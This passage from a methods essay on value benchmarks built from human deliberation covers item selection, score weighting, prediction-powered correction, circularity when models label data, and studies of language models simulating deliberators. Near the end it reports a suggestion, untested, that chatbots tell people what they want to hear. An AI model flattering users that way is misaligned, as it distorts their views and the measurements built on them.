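Five hundred contested items may also be too few. *The Gray Area* (2026) found that Reddit moderators disagreed in about one in seven cases, and *Venire* (2024), which describes a system for choosing moderation cases for panel review, cites disagreement rates of 13% to 28%. If 28% of the benchmark's items needed discussion, the total, including the audit, would be 37,500 participant-hours, still less than a third of the full plan.

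### Selecting by expected change

Disagreement only roughly predicts where discussion will change the verdict. In the two-minute moral discussions that Navajas and colleagues held in Buenos Aires, the abortion scenario divided people most beforehand, but its average rating moved by only 0.3 points. The scenario about siblings divided them least, yet its average rating moved most, by 0.7 points, though part of that shift may have come from answering twice. Four scenarios are too few to establish a pattern, but ranking these by disagreement would have put them in the wrong order.

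A builder who wants accurate verdicts could rank items by expected squared shift per participant-hour. Squaring gives large errors more weight. Suppose discussion would probably move a familiar, evenly split item by 2 points, for a squared shift of 4. Another item has 89% support but a one-in-four chance of falling by 30 points. Its expected squared shift is 0.25 × 900 = 225, so it should come first even though its entropy is half that of the first item.

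Estimating these chances requires data from items that groups have already discussed. The builder could use the 600 items from the first round to check whether shifts are larger when people know little about an issue or have little confidence in their answers. A version of the *MicroTalk* procedure could also test each item directly, by having 20 people read one argument on each side and answer again. At a minute per person per item, testing the whole benchmark would take about 1,700 hours of participants' time. This test would favour items on which a short argument is persuasive, so the builder would still need to audit a random sample of the items the ranking left out.

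### Keeping the score representative

After selection, five sixths of the discussed items are contested, compared with a tenth of the benchmark. If the builder simply averaged a model's results over the 600, disputed questions would dominate its score. Each audited item has to stand for 45 items (4,500 ÷ 100), while each contested item stands only for itself:

overall gap = 0.1 × average gap on contested items + 0.9 × average gap on audited items

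Suppose a model's average gap from the human answers is 0.30 on contested items and 0.10 on audited ones. The weighted gap is 0.12, while a simple average over the 600 items is 0.27. The simple average would often make models look worse than they are. *The Gray Area* found that language models did worse on disputed moderation cases, and the models in the study of Reddit dilemmas described at the start had larger gaps where commenters were evenly split.

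Weighting makes the score depend heavily on the 100 audited items. If the gaps on those items have a standard deviation of 0.1, the overall score has a margin of error of about 0.02. An audit of 400 items would halve the margin but take another 7,500 participant-hours. Some readers will care more about how a model handles contested items, so builders should publish that score separately. They could also estimate verdicts on the items that nobody discussed, which would cover more of the benchmark but add prediction error.

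### Who decides what is contested

Whether an item looks contested depends on who answers the survey. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings from people inside and outside the groups that comments target. Outsiders rated content about Asians as less toxic than insiders did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. In *DisaBench*, each annotator gave the highest harm ratings to categories that matched their own experience of disability.

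A general survey can hide such differences. Suppose 10% of respondents belong to the group that a joke is about. If 90% of them find it unacceptable but only 5% of everyone else does, the overall share is 13.5% and the entropy is 0.57. The item looks fairly settled, although most of the people it concerns disagree with the majority. Builders could also select any item on which the majority within an affected group differs from the overall majority. A survey of 100 people would include only about ten from this group, so builders would need to recruit more of them. Someone also has to decide which groups to check, and that choice would affect which items are discussed.

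Intuition is an unreliable substitute for a survey. Schaekermann and colleagues asked workers to predict whether others would agree with them. The workers' balanced accuracy was 61% for the sentences about places and no better than chance (50%) for sarcasm.

The benchmark's funder may also prefer to treat some embarrassing questions as settled. Publishing the selection rule before the survey would make that harder. The builder could reserve, say, 50 of the 500 places for items that participants nominate with a reason. The random audit also gives some protection because nobody chooses its items.

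### Disagreement between models

Language models could replace the first survey very cheaply, but their disagreements predict people's disagreements only moderately well. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave one small model five different instructions, such as to focus on preventing harm or protecting free expression. The five versions then decided whether to remove each of 1,000 comments from a hate-speech dataset. The entropy of their votes correlated at 0.34 with disagreement among human annotators, which accounts for about 12% of the variation.

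A second method also compared the reasons that the versions gave and singled out cases where the reasons were similar but the decisions differed. This raised the correlation to 0.41. Given one comment from the quarter that divided people most and one from the rest, the method ranked them correctly 72% of the time. Wawer and Chudziak caution that versions may disagree because of missing context, the wording of the instructions or random variation, as well as competing values.

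The signal is especially weak when all the versions agree, because they share the same training and may have the same blind spots. If a benchmark builder skipped discussion whenever the versions agreed, people might never deliberate on the items where models confidently differ from the public, which are the most important ones for a value benchmark to identify. Using a model that is also being tested would be worse, since its own answers would help determine which questions people deliberated on.

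Model answers can also influence the people whose judgments the benchmark is supposed to record. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), an annotator changed 21 of 40 labels after seeing labels from four models, 12 of them to something close to a model's version. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) warns that labels made with a model's suggestions can inflate measures of how well models perform. Builders should therefore not show model answers to survey respondents or deliberators. They can still add items to the discussion list when models disagree, but they should never remove an item because models agree.

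## Predicting verdicts on items nobody discussed

After the two-stage scheme, the builder has first answers to all 5,000 items and deliberated verdicts on 600. For the other 4,400, somebody has to estimate what people would have said after a discussion that never took place. Since

deliberated verdict = first answers + shift

and the survey supplies the first answers, the builder only has to predict the shift. The 600 discussed items show how large shifts tend to be and on what kind of item. For the rest, the clues are the wording, the topic, the spread of the first answers and anything else the survey asked.

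### The 2018 experiment with fast and slow judgments

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried something similar with individuals. They used "deliberative" to mean that a person thought for longer, alone. They hoped to collect many quick judgments and a few slow ones, then have software predict the slow ones they hadn't collected.

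More than 800 people, mostly volunteers from social media, gave about 25,000 probability judgments on two kinds of question. Some were estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and people could not look anything up. Others asked whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and people could search the web. On the estimates, people answered within 15 seconds and could then revise twice, which gave judgments at 15, 75 and 255 seconds. On the political statements, the limits were 30, 120 and 480 seconds.

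The researchers hid some of the slow answers and tested several ways of predicting them. Most were forms of collaborative filtering, the technique behind film recommendations. The nearest-neighbour version finds people who answered other questions similarly and averages their answers. Singular value decomposition gives each person and each question a short list of numbers, chosen so that combining the two lists reproduces the known answers. It then combines the lists in the same way to predict the missing ones. Both methods treated one person's answers at three speeds as if they came from three different people. A Bayesian regression did not use people's identities, and instead fitted a straight line to everyone's answers to a question to show how they changed with time.

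The scores are mean squared errors, so lower is better. In the "3%" columns, the models could learn from the slow answers of only about 3% of the pairs of people and questions:

| Method | Estimates, all slow answers | Estimates, 3% | Statements, all slow answers | Statements, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
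| Singular value decomposition | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Bayesian regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Average response, given the true answer | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

The best method predicted slow estimates with a root-mean-square error of about 31 percentage points, compared with 37 for always predicting 50%. On political statements, the error fell only from 37 to 35 points. Hiding nearly all the slow answers made the predictions only slightly worse, but this may just mean that the slow answers contained little information that the fast ones didn't, rather than that a few slow answers are enough.

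Evans and colleagues thought so too, and concluded that their data was probably a poor testing ground. Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had expected. Differences between people were hard to tell from noise, and the researchers could not rule out that the best two thirds of participants were equally good. Collaborative filtering therefore had hardly any similarities to use, and the regression that ignored who was answering did about as well as any other method. There were fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, too few for the language models of the time to learn from the wording without overfitting.

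The test results include no comparison with simply repeating the fast answers. The random data split also meant that a question in the test could appear in the training data with other people's answers, but a benchmark builder needs predictions for items on which nobody has given a slow answer.

### What changes when the questions are about values

Some of these difficulties are smaller for a benchmark. The 2018 data had fewer than three slow answers per estimation question, and the aim was to predict each person's slow answer. A benchmark builder only needs to predict the distribution of about 100 people's answers, in which much of the individual noise averages out.

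The small gap between fast and slow answers is a harder problem. If discussion barely changes the verdict on short moral dilemmas, as in Buenos Aires, a predictor trained on them will learn to predict no change. That may be correct for those dilemmas, but it won't help with the policy question on which support falls by 30 points after discussion.

Value questions also lack a right answer for people to move towards. The last row of the table shows how much knowing the right answer helped in 2018. A method that knew whether each political statement was true, and predicted the average response to true or false statements accordingly, beat every other method on those statements. Today's language models could supply many of those answers, but they can't look up whether a chatbot should tell parents about a 15-year-old's questions. Evans and colleagues started a third task, which had no right answers,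 in which researchers judged how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

Political scientists have an older method for predicting how opinion would shift if people learned more facts, and it needs no discussion. They survey people's opinions and political knowledge, then use regression to estimate what everyone would say if they knew as much as the best-informed people of similar background. Suppose a population is half young and half old, and half of each group is well informed. Among the young, 70% of the less informed and 50% of the well informed support a proposal. Among the old, the figures are 50% and 40%. Overall support is currently 52.5%, and the estimate for an informed public is 45%.

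*Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) compared this method with a deliberative poll of the same people and found broadly similar estimates. Collective opinion shifted modestly on most issues, but substantially on a significant minority. The similarity between the estimates is encouraging, and adding a few knowledge questions to the first survey would cost little. However, informed people may differ from others in ways the regression leaves out, and the method cannot represent someone changing their mind because of another person's experience.

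### Forecasts by language models

Language models can also use an item's wording, which the 2018 methods could not. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports the largest relevant test, in which GPT-4 predicted 476 effects from 70 American survey experiments. The correlation between its predictions and the real effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) adds that the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies, which the model could not have seen in training, but low for field experiments and for differences between demographic groups.

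Predicted shifts can correlate highly with the real ones and still be the wrong size. If a model predicted shifts of 4, 10 and 20 points where the real ones were 2, 5 and 10, the correlation would be perfect but the answer key would be wrong. Accuracy also depends on subject matter. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments, but lower accuracy on those involving social norms and ethical dilemmas, which make up much of a value benchmark.

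The evidence on deliberating groups is thinner. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) predicted how groups would respond to different versions of foreign-policy scenarios, such as one that described an outcome as lives lost instead of lives saved. They correctly predicted the direction of the difference in five of six comparisons. But these comparisons were between groups that read different versions, and a builder needs to know how one group's answers change after a discussion. Zhu and colleagues used simulated participants. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) went further in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* and trained models to stand in for particular people. A builder who only wants the final percentages could have a model predict them directly, without simulating participants.

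No published study appears to have shown a model some items with their deliberated verdicts, then tested how well it predicts verdicts on topics it has not seen, given the item, the briefing and the first answers. Data for a first attempt exists, but DeliberationBench has only 65 proposals to learn from.

### Correcting the average

A predictor's errors will probably lean in some direction. It might, for instance, expect discussion to make people more permissive than it does. Prediction-powered inference, the method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed, uses the discussed items to measure this lean and remove it from an average. For a model's score, the relevant average is its gap Δ from the human answers:

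corrected average gap = average predicted gap on all items + average of (real gap − predicted gap) on deliberated items

The predicted gap is the difference between the tested model's answers and the predicted verdict. The real gap uses the verdict that people reached.

Groups discussed a random 100 of the 4,500 less contested items from the previous section. Suppose the average predicted gap is 0.09 over all 4,500 items and 0.08 on the discussed 100, where the average real gap is 0.10. The predictions for those 100 were too low by 0.02 on average, so the corrected estimate for all 4,500 is 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11. Without predictions, the builder would have reported 0.10. The corrected estimate is higher because the predicted gap is smaller on the random 100 than over all 4,500, which suggests that the 100 were slightly easier than the rest. Groups discussed all 500 contested items, and if the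 gap on those is 0.30, the model's overall gap is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.129.

The margin of error depends on how much the prediction errors vary:

margin = 1.96 × √( variance of prediction errors ÷ n + variance of predicted gaps ÷ N )

Here n is 100 and N is 4,500, so the second term hardly matters. If real gaps have a standard deviation of 0.10, using the 100 discussed items alone gives a margin of 0.020. If prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.07, adding the predictions lowers the margin to 0.014. Without them, the builder would need participants to discuss about 100 more items to get the same precision, which would take 2,500 participant-hours.

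Poor predictions can make matters worse. With an error standard deviation of 0.12, the margin would grow to 0.024. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the predictions a weight λ between 0 and 1, estimated from the data:

corrected average gap = average real gap on deliberated items + λ × (average predicted gap on all items − average predicted gap on deliberated items)

At λ = 1 this gives 0.11 again, and at λ = 0 the predictions drop out and it gives 0.10. The best weight depends on the correlation r between predicted and real gaps. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) uses such a correlation to work out how many human observations the combined data is equivalent to, and how to divide a budget between people and predictions. With plenty of predictions and the best weight, n discussed items count as roughly n ÷ (1 − r²) items. A hundred items would count as 110 if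 r is 0.3, 133 if it is 0.5 and 526 if it is 0.9.

In practice, adding simulated answers to human data can improve accuracy by almost nothing. With a quarter of the human data from the individual version of their experiments, Zhu and colleagues got an average error of 0.086. Adding simulated answers with an estimated weight, typically only about 0.11 to 0.12, lowered the error to 0.085, while giving them full weight raised it to 0.100. They used GPT-4o, which newer models have replaced. Unlike them, a benchmark builder already has people's survey answers from before discussion, and the method can use these as predictions by assuming they won't change. On items where discussion changes little, the gap between a tested model and the survey should already track the gap between that model and people's verdicts after discussion fairly well. A language model's predictions are worth adding only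 if they raise that correlation further.

### Why the correction does not fix individual items

The method corrects a model's average gap and leaves the predicted verdicts as uncertain as before. Suppose groups have discussed four items, and the builder adds the average error to each prediction:

| Item | Predicted gap | Real gap | Error | Prediction plus average error (0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
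| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.25 | +0.10 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.29 |

The average is now exactly right, at 0.215, but items B and D are further off than before. A builder could therefore publish a model's corrected score over thousands of items, but should not cite an item nobody discussed as evidence that the model disagrees with the public on that question.

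The builder also has to correct the gaps rather than the verdicts, and do so separately for each tested model. If half the predicted verdicts are 10 points too high and half are 10 points too low, their average error is zero, so correcting the verdicts by that average would change nothing. A model that matched the real verdicts perfectly would still show a gap of 10 points on every item.

The correction works only if the items used for it are a random sample of the items it applies to, so the 500 contested items can't correct the other 4,500. The predictor also must not be trained on the items used to correct it, or its errors there will look too small. The contested items can serve as training data because the correction doesn't use them. If the builder also wants to train on the random 100, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a way. In its simplest form, the builder divides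 the items into, say, five parts, trains on four, predicts the fifth, and rotates until every item has a prediction from a model that was not trained on its verdict. This uses scarce data better than setting some aside only for training.

### Testing the predictor

Before relying on any predictions, the builder should test them on verdicts withheld from the predictor. Choosing these verdicts at random, as in 2018, makes the test too easy. In the polls that Hewitt and colleagues used for DeliberationBench, proposals on the same theme shared briefing material, rooms and persuasive speakers, so a predictor given the opinion shifts on two of them could predict the third by copying those shifts.

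To test predictions on new topics, a builder could train on 11 of the 12 topics in DeliberationBench, predict the twelfth, and repeat until each topic has been held out once. Holding out each of the four polls in turn would be stricter, because topics from one poll share participants. A language model may already have been trained on published poll results, so the final test should use unpublished verdicts.

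A predictor should also beat the assumption that nothing changes. Here are four invented items, with the percentage in favour:

| Item | First answers | Predicted verdict | Deliberated verdict | Error of "no change" | Error of predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 66 | 62 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 45 | 41 | 44 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 70 | 76 | 73 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 89 | 74 | 59 | 30 | 15 |

The usual summary is

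skill = 1 − (predictor's mean squared error ÷ mean squared error of "no change")

which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the baseline and negative for worse ones. The predictor scores 0.72, entirely because of item 4. On the other three items its skill is −1.4. It could still be useful for spotting items that need a discussion, but the builder would do better to leave most verdicts at their first answers.

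Language models can fail to beat this baseline. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, had five of them imitate participants in an American deliberative poll. On questions about the opposing party, real participants' answers moved by an average of 0.21 points on an eleven-point scale, and a prediction of no movement would have been closer to that average than any of the five models' predictions. A slightly tougher baseline would predict that every answer moves a little towards the middle, because *Beyond Polarization* found modestly more such movement among people who deliberated than among controls.

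Part of any measured prediction error comes from error in the verdict itself. If a predictor typically misses verdicts by 9 points, and the verdicts have the standard error of 6.9 points calculated earlier for ten rooms, the predictor's own error is about √(9² − 6.9²) = 5.8 points.

Each prediction also needs a range, and the builder has to check that the ranges are calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 held-out verdicts fall inside their 90% ranges. If only 70 do, the ranges are too narrow. For the predictor just described, a 90% range for a measured verdict would extend about 15 points either way, so a prediction of 55% in favour would not establish which side has the majority. Calibration on familiar topics doesn't guarantee calibration on new ones. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from Ought, the research organisation that worked on the 2018 study, made it a central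 aim for a system to recognise an unfamiliar case and act cautiously, for example by asking a person. In a benchmark, that would mean sending the item to a group for discussion.

### When a language model helps write the answer key

If a language model predicts the verdicts, its predictions become the standard for scoring other language models. Researchers who evaluate search engines have already met this problem, because they would like models to replace the people who judge which documents are relevant to a query. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) calls the problem circularity and notes that a model scored against its own labels could get an inflated or even perfect score. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) points out that a system better than the labelling model loses points wherever it improves on the labels.

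This can turn a ranking upside down. Suppose a predictor picks the deliberated majority's answer on 80 of 100 yes-or-no items. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more:

| | Agreement with the deliberated majority | Agreement with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 95 |
| Model B | 95 | 85 |

Model A looks better because it shares 15 of the predictor's mistakes, while model B shares only 5. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that the order always reverses when, as here, the tested models are right on every yes-or-no question that the labelling model gets right. Real models get some of those questions wrong. When the researchers ranked ten leading models on a test of general knowledge, using labels from a model with 79% accuracy, the labels badly scrambled the order but did not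 fully reverse it. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar pattern for search engines. Model-made labels were least reliable at ranking the best systems, and some systems fell by as many as 50 places.

Prediction-powered inference removes this bias from a model's average score, because the correction is larger for models that the predictor scores too favourably. For example, suppose two models both have an average real gap of 0.10, but a predictor from the first model's family estimates the gaps at 0.06 and 0.09. The discussed items reveal average errors of 0.04 and 0.01, and adding these brings both estimates to 0.10, within the margin of error. Comparing corrections across developers would also show whether a predictor favours models from its own family.

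The protection is weaker for individual topics. If the 4,500 items cover 45 topics, the random 100 include only two or three per topic, too few to correct a separate score for medical ethics, for example. The correction can also save only a limited amount of discussion. Dorner and colleagues show that when the labelling model is no more accurate than the model being tested, even the best method of this kind can at most halve the number of human labels needed. That result is for scores that count each answer as right or wrong, and a gap measured in percentage points may behave somewhat differently. But a builder would be unwise to plan on discussing only a tenth of the items and having a model predict the rest.

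Predicting verdicts from the first survey avoids most of the circularity. These predictions use people's first answers, the topic and a few knowledge questions, so they don't depend on a language model that may be related to those being tested. A benchmark builder could start with them and add a language model only if it does clearly better on held-out topics. It would then help to average predictions from several developers' models and publish each tested model's score with and without those predictions. The published answer key should leave out the predicted verdicts, because developers might train their models on them, which would teach the models to match another model's predictions about the public.

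## Language models in place of human deliberators

A language model can predict a verdict directly as a percentage, but it can also simulate the discussion by playing the participants. If simulated groups reached the same verdicts as human groups, a benchmark builder could run all 50,000 discussions in the running example without recruiting anyone.

### How a simulated deliberation works

Researchers usually start from survey records of real people. They turn each record into a persona, a short description that might include the person's age, region, occupation and party. They then instruct a model to answer the survey as that person, read a briefing and answer again. In fuller versions, several simulated participants, or agents, also discuss the issue before the final survey. They take turns writing a few sentences, and the model receives the transcript so far before each turn. The agents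 are often a single model prompted with different personas.

Advocates of simulated deliberation point out that people have limited time to take part. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) argue in *HABERMOLT* that an AI mediator speeds up mediation but leaves participants with as much to read and write as before. In *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, Rountree and Gastil (2026) propose using simulations to train facilitators and to give urgent policy advice. They want simulations only to support human judgment, but a benchmark with simulated verdicts would replace it. Simulation would also be much cheaper. Even if simulating ten rooms cost twenty times as much as the 100 model runs priced earlier, an item would cost $10 instead of $922.

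### Personas that only read

Wali and Tayyab tested the simplest version, without discussion. They built personas for 526 participants in America in One Room, a national deliberative poll that took place in 2019, from 13 attributes such as party, education and income. Five models answered on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after a balanced briefing, without seeing their earlier answers. Five of the questions measured hostility to the other party, for instance whether "those people" think clearly:

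| | Change in hostility | Personas tested |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 526 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 526 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 100 |

GPT-5.1 did better on policy but still moved in the wrong direction on 12 of 47 questions. People may have barely moved on some of these either, so the direction would mean little.

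The comparison is not entirely fair because, as Wali and Tayyab acknowledge, the personas only read the briefing, while the real participants also talked in moderated small groups and heard competing experts. Meeting political opponents probably makes people less hostile to them, so even a perfect simulation of someone who only read the briefing might not show the change. Information alone did little to change policy opinions in the New Haven and Tanzanian experiments described earlier. DeepSeek V3's tiny shift could therefore be about right for people who only read. But one briefing can't have made the same kind of people both half a point more hostile and 1.4 points less hostile, so at least some of the models must be wrong about readers too.

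Vague wording explains part of GPT-5.1's result. The questions did not define "those people", and 200 of the 526 personas were Independents, who have no obvious opposing party. Hostility rose most among Independents, by 0.69 points. When the researchers excluded them and named the other party, hostility rose by only 0.24 points.

In a control condition, the personas read Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess instead of the briefing. GPT-5.1 and Gemini personas both became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the change in real people after a deliberative poll. Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's hostility. The result also suggests that almost any text placed before a question can change a model's answer, so a measured shift may have little to do with weighing arguments.

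In an exploratory test, the researchers made the comparison fairer by showing each persona other personas' responses after the briefing. GPT-5.1's rise in hostility shrank from 0.50 to 0.17 points. Gemini's fall, however, grew from 6.5 times the human fall to 18 times, or nearly four points on the scale. A procedure that brings one model closer to the human result can move another much further from it, and a builder would need human data to find out which had happened.

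These models date from December 2024 to November 2025. A more recent study tested newer ones and let them talk.

### A simulated nuclear poll

In 2017 a South Korean deliberative poll considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, created 498 agents from respondents' records in the first survey, choosing records that matched the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. Each persona gave a person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who took a side:

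| | Before information | After information | After discussion | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | +2.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | −2.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | −24.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | −14.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | +1.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | −46.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | +5.9 |

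The real panel recommended resuming construction, but simulations with all six models ended with a majority for halting it, even though each model gave the correct outcome when the researchers asked about it directly. Giving the plant a fictional name didn't bring the simulations meaningfully closer to the panel.

A benchmark builder could take the first answers from a survey of real people and use the simulation only to estimate how much those answers would change. DeepSeek V4.1 estimated the change almost exactly, and GPT-6-sol missed it by 5 points. But assuming no change would have missed by only 2.2 points, closer than five of the six models came. DeepSeek's success on a single question may also be luck. Its agents gained 5 points after the information and lost 3 in the discussion, while the panel gained 2 and then did not change.

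The panel's steady percentages don't show how many members made up their minds. At first, 35.8% were undecided, and by the end only 3.3% were. When the researchers offered agents an undecided option, GPT-6-sol's agents chose it 11% of the time at the start and never after the debate. A simulation that forces everyone to take a side would miss the drop in undecided members, which was the main change in this poll.

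Jang and colleagues also tested whether the discussion had any effect. In a control condition, each agent wrote its three contributions without seeing anyone else's. The final percentages were within 9 points of those from the group debates for every model, so much of the change in the agents' positions happened even when they heard from no one else. In another test, agents read an argument against their position with different labels attached. GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides 93% of the time when the argument was labeled as their own last contribution, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was labeled as an expert's and 18% when it was labeled as another participant's, which is the source of nearly all the arguments a person hears in a deliberating group.

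The simulated debate was much simpler than the real event, which lasted three days and included experts and moderators. The researchers ran it between August and October 2026, so most of the models were new, but they turned off step-by-step reasoning. They used Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model, only to judge transcripts. A stronger model with reasoning and more detailed personas might do better.

So far, though, general progress in AI hasn't clearly helped. In the same study, 640 Korean personas answered eight policy questions, and GPT-6-sol's answers differed from the national surveys by an average of 31 percentage points, compared with 30 for the much older GPT-4.1 mini. On the nuclear question, GPT-6-sol estimated opinion within demographic groups more accurately, with an average error of 10 points instead of 16, but its final result was further from the panel's.

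The personas also varied too little. Two Koreans of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices from a list of policies 4% to 8% of the time. Two GPT-6-sol personas matched on the same characteristics did so 46% to 47% of the time. Simulating 100 such people would therefore give a benchmark builder far less variety than asking 100 real ones.

### How much simulated groups agree

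In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used a logic puzzle because nobody can tell whether a simulated group has agreed on something sensible when the question has no right answer. Participants see four cards and choose which ones to turn over to check a rule, such as that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Shao replayed 100 human group discussions with one agent per participant. Each agent started from that participant's own answer, which was often wrong.

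In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, 51.1% ended in full agreement. When DeepSeek V4 Flash played the participants, 85.2% of groups did so in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. A second comparison, based on the answers people submitted in 98 groups, found almost the same gaps between humans and the model. Restricting the comparison matters because about a fifth of the human participants never posted, while the agents almost always did. Counting silent people's earlier answers as their final ones would have made the human groups look much more divided.

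Agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" so that the model would not recognise the puzzle, 98.7% of groups in the reasoning mode still reached agreement. In 74% of all groups, everyone agreed on a wrong answer.

Unlike in the nuclear simulation, seeing other agents' messages made a big difference in chat mode, raising agreement on the original puzzle from 31% to 87%. In reasoning mode, agreement was already 91% without any messages, because the agents mostly solved the puzzle separately and got the same answer. Shao also replayed a discussion of the ethics of AI in hiring among 20 students in Japan, and the agents changed their opinions less than the students had. That sample is tiny, but if the error can go in either direction, a builder can't correct simulated verdicts by subtracting a standard amount of agreement.

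*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) measured the spread of opinion directly, using 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies and models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Groups of five agents without personas started with about a third of the diversity of the human assemblies, based on the distance between members' survey answers. People moved closer together during deliberation, while the agents moved slightly apart. Mixing models from different companies increased the initial diversity only a little.

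It is hardly surprising that copies of one model with identical instructions think alike, so Flechtner also ran a pilot with personas. A computer sorted the real participants of each assembly into five clusters by their views, and each agent received the profile of one cluster. This made the groups more diverse than the human ones, but their deliberation did not become more human. Flechtner measured it with the Deliberative Reason Index, which checks whether people who share reasons also share preferences. For each pair of members, one correlation compares their views on the relevant considerations and another compares their rankings of the policies:

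index = 1 − 2 × average | correlation on considerations − correlation on policies |

If the two correlations differ by 0.2 on average, the index is 0.6. Deliberation raised the index by about 0.10 in the human assemblies. Agents without personas gained only 0.03, even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, and agents with personas showed no significant change. The largest gain was on a local question about a bridge. The index fell on contested subjects such as begging and healthcare reform, which are the kind of items for which a benchmark builder most needs deliberation.

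Training models on human discussions may help more than giving them better instructions. *DEBATE* (2025) collected messages and private opinions from 2,788 Americans in 697 groups on 107 topics, then had models play the participants. Models without special training converged too much. After training on some of the conversations, three small open models came closer to human levels of agreement, including on topics they had not seen, but they still did not match how people changed their minds. A predictor of verdicts would have to pass a similar test on unseen topics. The results suggest that recordings of real deliberations would be useful even to a builder who hoped to simulate most of the others.

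### Agents that represent real users

On Low and colleagues' platform, an agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and then joins discussions while the user is away. Users can inspect and correct whatever the agent writes for them. This removes one weakness of personas, which is that nobody can object to being misrepresented.

The agents' opinions were still too alike. On a similarity measure where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who agreed to be interviewed may already have had more unusual views. If the interviews caused the difference, much of the time saved by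 using agents would be lost. Interviewing 100 people for five minutes about each of 5,000 items would take about 42,000 participant-hours, a third of the hours in the full plan.

### When a person talks to a model

When a real person talks to a chatbot, only the conversation partner is artificial, and the answers before and after the conversation are the person's own. If the person is simulated too, the model supplies the starting opinion, the arguments and the reaction to them, and it can get any of these wrong.

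Hewitt and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind for DeliberationBench. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of the 12 topics from the earlier deliberative polls and to one of six models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model for about ten minutes, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation.

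Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. The link was statistically significant for both the political and the chatbot questions, but absent among people who had talked about travel. The models differed in how accurate and enjoyable people found them, but not significantly in how they changed opinions.

In the chats, the standard deviation of answers grew by 0.10 to 0.11 points on the ten-point scale, whereas deliberation in the polls had reduced it by 0.13. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed in the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than a political opponent would, but they did not test this. The evidence that chats push people apart is weaker than the evidence that they fail to bring them together, because the growth in spread was not significantly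 different from that in the travel group (p = 0.07).

### Chats as a cheap form of deliberation

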